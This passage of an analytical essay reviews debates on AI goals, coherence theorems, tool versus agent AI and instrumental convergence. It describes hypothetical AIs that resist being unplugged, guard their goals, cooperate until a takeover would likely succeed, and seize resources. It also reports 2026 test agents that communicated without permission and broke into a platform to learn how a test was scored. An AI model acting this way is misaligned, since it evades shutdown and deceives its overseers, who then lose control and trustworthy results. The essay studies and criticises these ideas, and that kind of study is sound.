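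Müller and Cannon's example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of DeepMind's Go program. In the usual stories, it can work out that it will not win if somebody turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine clever enough to look beyond the board for threats would not also question its own goal.

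In a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agreed that a superintelligence could think about anything people can think about, but denied that it would have to reach the same conclusions. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a machine's goal is to win at Go. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", sparing humanity is not better when the number of wins is the same. If it means "leads to more happiness", the machine can agree that sparing humanity is better and still have no reason to care. It needs a standard to compare its goal with another, and its present goal is the only standard it has.

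Such a machine might still change its goal, given the right incentive. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, it will get a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

This answers Müller and Cannon for machines with a single fixed goal. But their best evidence is that people reconsider what they live for. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want, and leaves open whether people have final goals at all. If they don't, general intelligence does not require a final goal, and the expectation that an AI will judge everything by one fixed standard needs some other justification, which orthogonality does not provide.

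### Moral facts

Perhaps "better" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's goals. Häggström calls this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because relying on it to make an AI behave well requires three disputed claims: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all three together one chance in eight.

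Häggström is sceptical of the combination but admits he cannot rule it out. He also admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, since it assumes that a stable paperclip goal is possible, which is part of what the moral realist denies. Some philosophers would say that a mind with such a goal is not truly intelligent. Yudkowsky responds that a mind that can take apart planets to capture the energy of a star is dangerous whatever we call it.

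An AI that obeyed the true morality might not be safe for people either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the right thing to do is create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to do that, so a moral superintelligence might turn them into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested setting aside one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for people and animals.

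There are also possibilities between orthogonality and the Tall Order. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as moving around while the AI revises it. The goal can settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but always settles in the same place if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it can settle, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

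### Does intelligence need values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the separation of intelligence from values. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns, a chess game can follow some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities, and an intelligent system has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen argues that values determine which ones it ignores. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that an AI built to maximise one number would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

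He thinks language models avoid this problem because they learn human values and human knowledge together from the same texts. He says that if one were asked to design a highly efficient paperclip factory, its design would never use people as raw material.

Heylighen is right that no forecaster could examine every plan, which is a real difficulty for Yudkowsky's construction. But chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. A system needs a sense of what is relevant to *its* goal, but that sense need not be human or benevolent. On Heylighen's account, evolution shaped animals' values for survival and reproduction, and it produced parasites as well as devoted parents. His argument therefore suggests that intelligence needs some values, but not that those values must be good.

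His point about language models is about what today's methods produce, so it helps show which minds are likely but doesn't settle which are possible. Even with these models, he says, developers must add guardrails to make them refuse people who want help with a bomb or a blackmail note. Those guardrails would be unnecessary if every system that knew how to build a bomb were also unwilling to explain it.

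## Why was future AI pictured as an optimising agent?

The institute's writers expected a superintelligence to be an *optimising agent*, one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This did not follow from the claim that a machine could have any goal, since a machine might also have none. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but has no goals. The writers' two main reasons for expecting an optimising agent were Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence and a set of mathematical results about consistent choice.

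### Intelligence in bits

Yudkowsky thought of an intelligent system as one that makes unlikely things happen because it prefers them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, and find the share *p* that the system likes at least as much as the one it got. Its optimisation power is then

−log₂(*p*) bits.

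A system that gets the single best outcome out of a million has a *p* of one in a million, which corresponds to about 20 bits. Reaching any outcome in the best quarter counts as 2 bits, and each further bit halves the size of the target. The scale is logarithmic because the interesting targets are very small. Picking one particular string of 100 letters from all possible ones takes about 470 bits.

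The measure requires knowing what the system prefers, and a preference is easy to invent after the fact. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is a one-in-a-billion event, so somebody could always claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposed crediting a system with a goal only if doing so gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Saying that a coin wants to land heads is no shorter than saying that it always lands heads, so there is no reason to credit the coin with a goal. A goal does help to describe a strong chess player, because few people can predict the player's moves, but anyone who knows that the player wants to win can predict how the game will end.

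Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky addressed this a day later in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" excludes success by brute force, and "cross-domain" excludes a chess program such as Deep Blue.

Other readers complained that the number of bits depends mostly on how many outcomes there are and doesn't reflect how many attempts the system made. A program that tries a million random settings and keeps the best one scores about 20 bits without any cleverness. Dividing the score by the resources used helps, but Yudkowsky gave no rule for weighing time against energy or computing power. He accepted that nobody could calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to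 compare practical methods with.

Evolution scores very highly on this measure. Very few arrangements of the matter in an eye would let an animal see, yet natural selection found several. It also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, though evolution has no mind and could not have intended cruelty. Yudkowsky therefore found it a useful corrective for readers who pictured a powerful AI as a clever person. He still called evolution stupid by human standards, because it takes millions of years and whole ecosystems to produce what an engineer might design in a month.

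Evolution is a poor model of an agent, however, because it has no picture of the world and does not choose between actions. Yudkowsky's measure depends only on results, so it applies equally to a blind process and to a planner, and it does not show that a future AI will contain a utility function. The institute's writers relied on arguments about coherence to support that claim.

### The money pump

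Coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone whose choices do not fit a utility function will waste something they value. The standard example is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with C and $100. It pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has C and $1. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would have paid $2 to get A and stopped.

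The best-known theorem in this area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles and assumes four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
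- **Independence:** mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

The theorem states that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

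People break these conditions regularly. In a case devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Writing U for the utility of each sum in millions, the first choice implies that

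0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.01 × U(0),

and the second implies the exact reverse. No utility function fits both choices.

The theorem describes how a consistent chooser behaves. It does not show that an AI will be one, and it implies almost nothing about what such an AI would want. If an AI could predict everything with certainty, it would never have to choose between gambles, and the theorem would imply only that its preferences form a ranking. It seems very unlikely that a threat to humanity follows from that alone.

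Steve Omohundro tried to close part of this gap in 2008 by arguing that a self-improving system would notice that its inconsistencies wasted resources, and would rewrite itself until it had an explicit utility function to maximise. Yudkowsky similarly claimed that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Both arguments start with a system that already has aims but pursues them badly.

### Can twitching be rational?

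Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the objection that most later writers have discussed. The usual claim is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Shah (2018) replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this rules out no behaviour, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

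Katja Grace, the researcher who founded AI Impacts, explained the point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. Money-pump arguments have the same loophole, because the agent that went round in a circle may have wanted the trip. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares this to an airline claiming to have money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

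Shah's point is logically correct, and few of his critics denied it. Ngo (2019) broadly agreed with it in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, though he later lost confidence in the definitions he had used to defend it. Fernandez (2019) called the argument technically sound in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

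Yudkowsky's own test from 2008 provides one such connection. If the creature has twitched left or right at random 1,000 times, a utility function that picks out exactly those twitches takes about 1,000 bits to write down, as many as a plain list of them, and doesn't help predict the next one. "It wants to win at chess" takes a few words and helps predict thousands of games. By this test, the chess player has a goal and the twitching creature does not. But the test only works on behaviour we can already observe, so it gives no reason to expect goals in systems that nobody has built.

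Grace argued in reply that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. A system may look consistent from outside while its preferences conflict, which gives its makers, or the system itself, a reason to change it. Systems that waste less may also outcompete others.

Grace's example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the original. If the assistant wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to settle on one weighting. This assumes that it has those two wants, since an observer could also say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. The correction will probably produce a similar assistant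 that wastes less money, and is very unlikely to produce one that suddenly wants to twitch. Grace therefore expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed on average.

She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in Allais's case.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley collected passages in which writers on AI risk cited theorems as proof that agents who do not maximise expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. He argued that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their conditions, but not that an agent which breaks them will lose anything.

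The money pump argument counts against circular preferences, but completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, is harder to defend. Suppose an agent cannot compare two very different jobs, A and B. If it were indifferent, taking a dollar off A's salary would make it prefer B, but it still cannot compare them. It might swap A for B, then swap B for the slightly worse version of A, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. It then never suffers a sure loss, although no single utility function describes its preferences.

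A defender of coherence can rightly answer that the rule fills gaps in the agent's preferences as it makes choices. Once the agent has given up A, it behaves as though it ranked B above the worse version of A. But it fills only the gaps that its past choices happen to expose, and it might have filled them differently, so it is still very different from a machine with one fixed measure of how good the world is.

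The coherence arguments thus support the claim that a system has some reason to stop working against itself if it pursues particular outcomes and can revise itself. Whether it pursues outcomes depends on how people build it. Training can produce such a system, because a training process that scores a system on the final outcome will penalise strategies that go in circles. But people can also choose to build systems that don't pursue outcomes.

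### Karnofsky's three objections

In his May 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky accused the institute of assuming without argument that advanced AI would be an agent. When he had asked its supporters for their reasons, they had often referred him to Omohundro's 2008 paper. That paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so its definition already included the premise Karnofsky disputed.

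Karnofsky's alternative was *tool AI*, and his example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the user the best one. If the user dislikes that route, it shows another, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking the first. Karnofsky said that agents and tools differ in their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers could therefore build a tool by leaving out the step that carries out the action, provided that step can be separated from the calculation.

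He distinguished this from the "oracle" the institute had discussed, which he took to be an agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. A tool would need no box because it would not be trying to get out. It could also help people study how to build a safe agent, and might make all earlier work on Friendly AI unnecessary.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a self-improving AI must be an agent. He replied that people could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and end up with a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Someone might still build an agent to seize power, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore Friendly AI theory, so the sensible response was security against such people.

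Tools mattered so much to Karnofsky because he had no faith in the institute's own plan. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the institute switched on an AI it had proved Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that an AI with a perfect utility function could still do great harm if its picture of the world was faulty. He also argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and the institute could not test this one before switching the AI on.

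His remaining major objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Programmers might also find it hard to separate intelligence from friendliness. They judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so making it cleverer was much the same job as making it do what people wanted. He thought there was at least a 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

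He mentioned some more familiar doubts, for instance that a hostile superintelligence might prefer to bargain with people. Humans dislike mosquitoes and are far cleverer, yet have not wiped them out. But he said he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation itself. He said it had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, its two most famous supporters, disagreed with its main views. He thought it considered itself unusually rational but had not tested this by achieving anything outsiders could recognise. He also rejected the argument that such an important cause deserves money even if its chance of success is tiny, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

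### What the institute answered

Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool powerful enough to be useful would be much more complex than Google Maps. A real planner's suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what it is told to look for. Mathematicians took about 30 years to find a computer method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A machine that could find such methods by itself would have to do original research and write its own programs, whereas Google Maps scores routes on a map.

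The user might also be unable to judge the answer. A full explanation of why Deep Blue recommends a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine gives a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check it. Telling the machine to give explanations that people accept creates another problem, because it may then choose them for their effect on people. One reader imagined asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

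That example is weaker against Karnofsky than it looks, because his tool would print its results by a fixed method and would not choose its words for their effect on the reader. The problem of checking the results is more serious. Suppose one plan scores 95 only because nobody thought to include its dangerous side effect in the score, and a harmless plan scores 90. The tool will rank the dangerous plan first without any intention to deceive, and a user who cannot follow the reasoning may carry it out.

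In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise using AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. He suggested computing AIXI's best policy, printing it, questioning the program about the policy's effects, and changing the settings until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what to ask. AIXI predicts its inputs with an enormous mixture of programs, and its designers cannot tell which parts of those programs represent people or buildings. AIXI also could not have a goal about anything except its inputs. This is a good objection to using AIXI as a tool, but it applies equally to using AIXI as a Friendly agent.

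Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in millionths of a second. He thought people notice the programs that need their approval and forget the rest. Earlier thinkers such as Good and Vinge had not seen tool AI as the obvious answer either, so he thought it unfair to call the institute negligent for not having discussed it. He argued that people would need the same experts the institute wanted to train to decide whether a tool was safe.

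Yudkowsky questioned Karnofsky's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of disaster, asking how he could know in advance that 100 excellent researchers would miss something. Human values are complicated, but the brain that contains them is finite. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if he had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, conceded more in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked endorsements and that its leaders had overestimated their own rationality. He also said that a Friendly AI team might well use tools in its research. His main argument against relying on tools was that agents are more powerful and therefore profitable to build, so even if six teams stick to tools, the seventh may not. If each of seven teams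 independently has a 90 per cent chance of sticking to tools, the chance that all of them do is only 48 per cent.

He also replied that the case for worrying about AI assumed only that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. It did not depend on a hard takeoff or any particular design. This case is much easier to defend than the scenario Karnofsky had attacked, but it gives much weaker support to the institute's particular line of research.

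### Services instead of a single mind

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose ideas about nanotechnology had once alarmed Yudkowsky, offered a fuller alternative in a 2019 report. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a program. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own improvement, as Good had predicted. No single system would need to rewrite itself or have plans for the world. Drexler also argued, much as Shah did, that we learn little about a system from being able to describe it with a utility function.

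His proposal separates the ability to do any task from having one goal that covers everything, which the early picture had combined. A large company, for example, can do thousands of things that no employee could do alone. But companies also pursue goals, which suggests a difficulty with the proposal. If customers want a whole project done, somebody has to connect the services and decide what happens next, and it may be cheaper to let an AI do that as well.

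### From chat to agents

The first widely used language models were closer to Karnofsky's tools than to agents. They produced text when a person asked for it, and the person decided what to do with it. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, posted in April, West (2023) asked LessWrong's readers who had been right, and one answer favoured Karnofsky. That was reasonable at the time, because the models could write essays, explain proofs and fix code with little sign that they needed goals of their own. However, they did not closely resemble the tools he had described, such as Google Maps, because they were far more general.

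By 2026 companies were selling language models as agents. A user gives the agent a task, and it searches the web, runs programs, looks at the results and decides on the next step, sometimes for hours. The research agents whose success rates OpenAI reported that autumn work this way. Part of the change needed very little new technology, because a program that shows a model's suggestion to a person can instead carry it out, return the result to the model and prompt it for the next step. Companies also trained models with rewards for finishing tasks, which made them better agents.

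Karnofsky was therefore right that a very capable AI need not be an agent, and that programmers can separate advice from action. The institute had assumed otherwise without a good argument. Muehlhauser was right that the separation would not last once agents were more profitable. West's post quotes a stronger version of Muehlhauser's point, that tools will also be less intelligent than agents because a system learns more by acting. The success of training models on tasks partly supports this, though early models became quite capable by learning from text alone.

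Karnofsky had also described how a tool might safely gain independence: people would let it skip a particular kind of review once experience showed that the step worked. Agents have spread more in this way than through the single, irreversible launch he and Yudkowsky argued about, although much of the speed has come from competition. He expected only a reckless programmer to release an agent to gain an advantage. Theorems about consistent preferences had little to do with the releases that followed, which ordinary companies made because customers would rather have the work done than be told how to do it.

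## Why would a machine with a harmless goal be dangerous?

Steve Omohundro argued that an agent that maximises expected utility is not safe just because its goal is as dull as winning at chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain *drives*, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2008.

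According to Omohundro, a goal-seeking system would try to understand its own workings and improve them. Once it had given itself an explicit utility function, it would guard that function against changes and protect whatever it uses to measure its success. For example, a robot that wants to win games and keeps a tally of its wins has a reason to stop anyone from typing in a higher number. The system would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

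In a talk on the paper, at a conference where another speaker discussed the ethics of military robots, Omohundro warned that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful" (*AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives*, 2009, on his website, Self-Aware Systems). He gave the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the same website. A chess robot whose only goal is to win has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it would win no more games and so gives that future a very low score. This reasoning challenges the common claim that people can always unplug a robot that misbehaves.

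*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that real chess programs cannot reason this way, because a program's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities it searches. A chess program searches chess positions, so it cannot consider guarding its plug. This is right about Deep Blue, and it means that "of any design" was too strong. But the objection does not apply to a system whose plans cover the world outside the game, which is the kind Omohundro had in mind.

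### Bostrom's five means

Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would call this a drive. His instrumental convergence thesis of 2012 is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, of which he named five, because these serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

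The first is *self-preservation*. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, even if it places no value on its own survival. But if a program can copy itself, it may not matter which copy survives, as long as something goes on pursuing the goal.

For such programs, Bostrom thought *goal-content integrity*, or keeping the same final goals, was more fundamental than survival, for the same reason that Gandhi refused the pill. He allowed several exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to trade with it. It might want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might even delete part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to justify. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan,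 Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

*Cognitive enhancement* helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But thinking takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

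*Technological perfection* means finding ways to get more out of the same inputs. A new technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. An agent that ruled the world might also avoid some inventions, such as cheap weapons, in case its rule broke down and others used them.

The last is *resource acquisition*, which Bostrom thought had almost no natural stopping point. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch could give it access to much of the observable universe, so even slight benefits would justify the launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers to plan for the planet and defences to protect it. A modest goal would not necessarily prevent this. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check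 repeatedly that there were 32. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or there was something it preferred to do.

Bostrom's exceptions apply most widely to agents that lack advanced technology or face rivals of similar power. Such an agent may find that expansion takes too many resources or that others have already taken what it wanted. The thesis is therefore most alarming when applied to a superintelligence without serious rivals, which means it relies on the sudden, local takeoff that Hanson doubted.

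### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known illustration before the paperclip maximiser was an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described the AI turning all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone in the process. He recalled hearing a version of the story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

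Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 1 to settling the hypothesis correctly and 0 to anything else. With the computers it has been given, its chance of success is 90 per cent. With the whole solar system, it would be 99.9 per cent. If the AI were certain it could take the solar system and would lose nothing by doing so, its expected utility would rise from 0.9 to 0.999. It would therefore take the solar system even if this killed everyone on Earth, because its utility function gives no weight to their deaths.

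Now suppose the attempt might fail, and that people would then switch the AI off before it found a proof. If the attempt has an even chance of working, it is worth about 0.5, so the AI does better by working on the mathematics, which is worth 0.9. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of working exceeds about 90 per cent (0.9 ÷ 0.999). Until then, the AI behaves exactly like one that would never harm anybody. Bostrom made the same point with an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while that helped, and turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying them.

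In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no such disaster followed. The proof did not require a planet's worth of computers, and the AI was good enough at mathematics to help without trying to seize them. This refutes some lessons that people might have taken from the story, including the idea that giving a capable AI this problem would be enough to cause a disaster.

The proof is much weaker evidence about the argument, which concerns an agent whose only goal is the answer and which has the power to take whatever would make the answer more certain. Nobody has built such an agent and given it the problem. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over the solar system would also have behaved well in the calculation above, whatever its goal. So we should expect an uneventful proof both from a harmless system and from a dangerous but weak one.

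In 2001 Yudkowsky presented the story as a sceptic's argument against short definitions of Friendliness. He answered that the story shocks people only because everyone listening, including the sceptic, already knows the AI is behaving badly. If an AI could fully understand the judgement people use to see this, its designers might not need to compromise. He hoped for a machine that did not treat a request as its only goal.

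### Two attempts at a proof

MIRI later tried to formulate the argument mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a universe divided into separate regions. The agent chooses actions in each region, and some actions consume or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions, and it always finds the best possible plan.

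Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live. Suppose also that it can take resources from there, recover whatever resources it spends doing so, and use what it takes to do better elsewhere than it could with no extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then includes taking resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it has more to gain elsewhere.

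Their toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently ruining that bit, to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the human region contains four bits and another region contains four 0s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the other region. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of the other region's bits to change the remaining two, and it scores 2. If it burns the four human bits, it scores 4. An agent that also wanted 1s in the human region would still rearrange it, possibly in a way people didn't want.

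In the model, a powerful AI trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would, which undercuts the common reassurance that it would prefer to trade. It also has no reason to leave Earth's resources behind if they are worth more than the resources used to collect them. This holds even though space contains far more energy than Earth, another common reassurance, because that energy only gives the AI a reason to go into space as well.

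Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their result follows almost directly from their assumptions. Their agent knows the consequences of everything it does and never makes a mistake. It is also not part of the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. They concluded that designers should either avoid building such maximisers or give them goals that protect what people value.

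In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues wanted a result that covered many possible goals. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They asked what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose the agent can either enter an "off" state for good or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. If all four rewards differ, the "off" state gets the highest one in only a quarter of the shuffles, so staying on is best in the other three-quarters. With 99 other states, staying on is best in 99 per cent of shuffles.

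Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the alternative is. They also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting shuffles of an agent's values is weak evidence of what any actual agent will want. He notes that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would turn him into a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

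He also proposes replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most shuffles make going there the better choice, so the danger would be easy to avoid. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. This is a strong objection, because the number of states depends on how somebody chose to describe the problem.

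Thorstad objects more broadly that the usual argument conflates three claims: that power would help most agents, that most agents would seek it, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. That is fair, though the original argument was about a machine that lacks these other concerns. Thorstad replies that language models seem to have them. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, an example from Stuart Russell, and it refused for the right reasons.

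In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tested the thesis by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In any single choice between two actions, such desires are as likely to favour one as the other. But he found that when Sia has more than two options, or makes a series of choices, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to choose actions that may give her more choices later and, in many situations, to keep her desires.

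Only the bias towards keeping desires is on Bostrom's list. The bias towards having more choices later can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same two options again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with safety, so random desires will probably lead her to play. Gallow concluded that such biases give only weak support to the claim that superintelligence would be disastrous by default.

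When readers objected, Gallow invited them to propose a better way of assigning probabilities to Sia's possible desires. One answer is that people do not give machines random desires about every detail of history. A goal such as "settle the Riemann hypothesis" specifies one result and leaves nearly everything else open. An agent with only that goal could use more computers, whereas Sia is as likely to dislike having them as to want them. This answer helps Bostrom's case, but it relies on an assumption about how people will build the machine instead of starting from ignorance about its goals.

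The philosopher Tarsney gives the best general reply to the critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival usually increases an agent's power in this sense, because a living agent can often get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

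Tarsney and Gallow disagree largely about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney can count a proof found on borrowed computers and a proof found on stolen ones as the same outcome, but Gallow counts them as different outcomes, and Sia might care about the difference.

Tarsney also proved that his approach has limits, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an even chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to 60 per cent, leaving the others at 20 per cent each. An agent that wants only to avoid one particular outcome does better in the first position, where its chance of success is 100 per cent instead of 80. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better in the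 second, where its chance is 60 per cent instead of 50. We therefore can't say which position gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because absolute power would be useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts much about an AI with a real chance of dominating the world, but perhaps little about one that has to coexist with many rivals. Bostrom's own exceptions had led to a similar conclusion.

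### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

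This partly resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Knowing how a test is scored is useful whatever the test asks for, and Bostrom expected agents to value information for this reason. The agents also treated somebody else's property as a means to their own ends. But the motive METR identified was specific to the test they were taking, not a general wish for survival or unlimited resources. A maximiser with long-term plans would also have had reason to avoid an attack that people were likely to notice. Training may be a simpler explanation, since a model rewarded for high scores can learn to look for whatever determines the score without having one fixed goal for the world.

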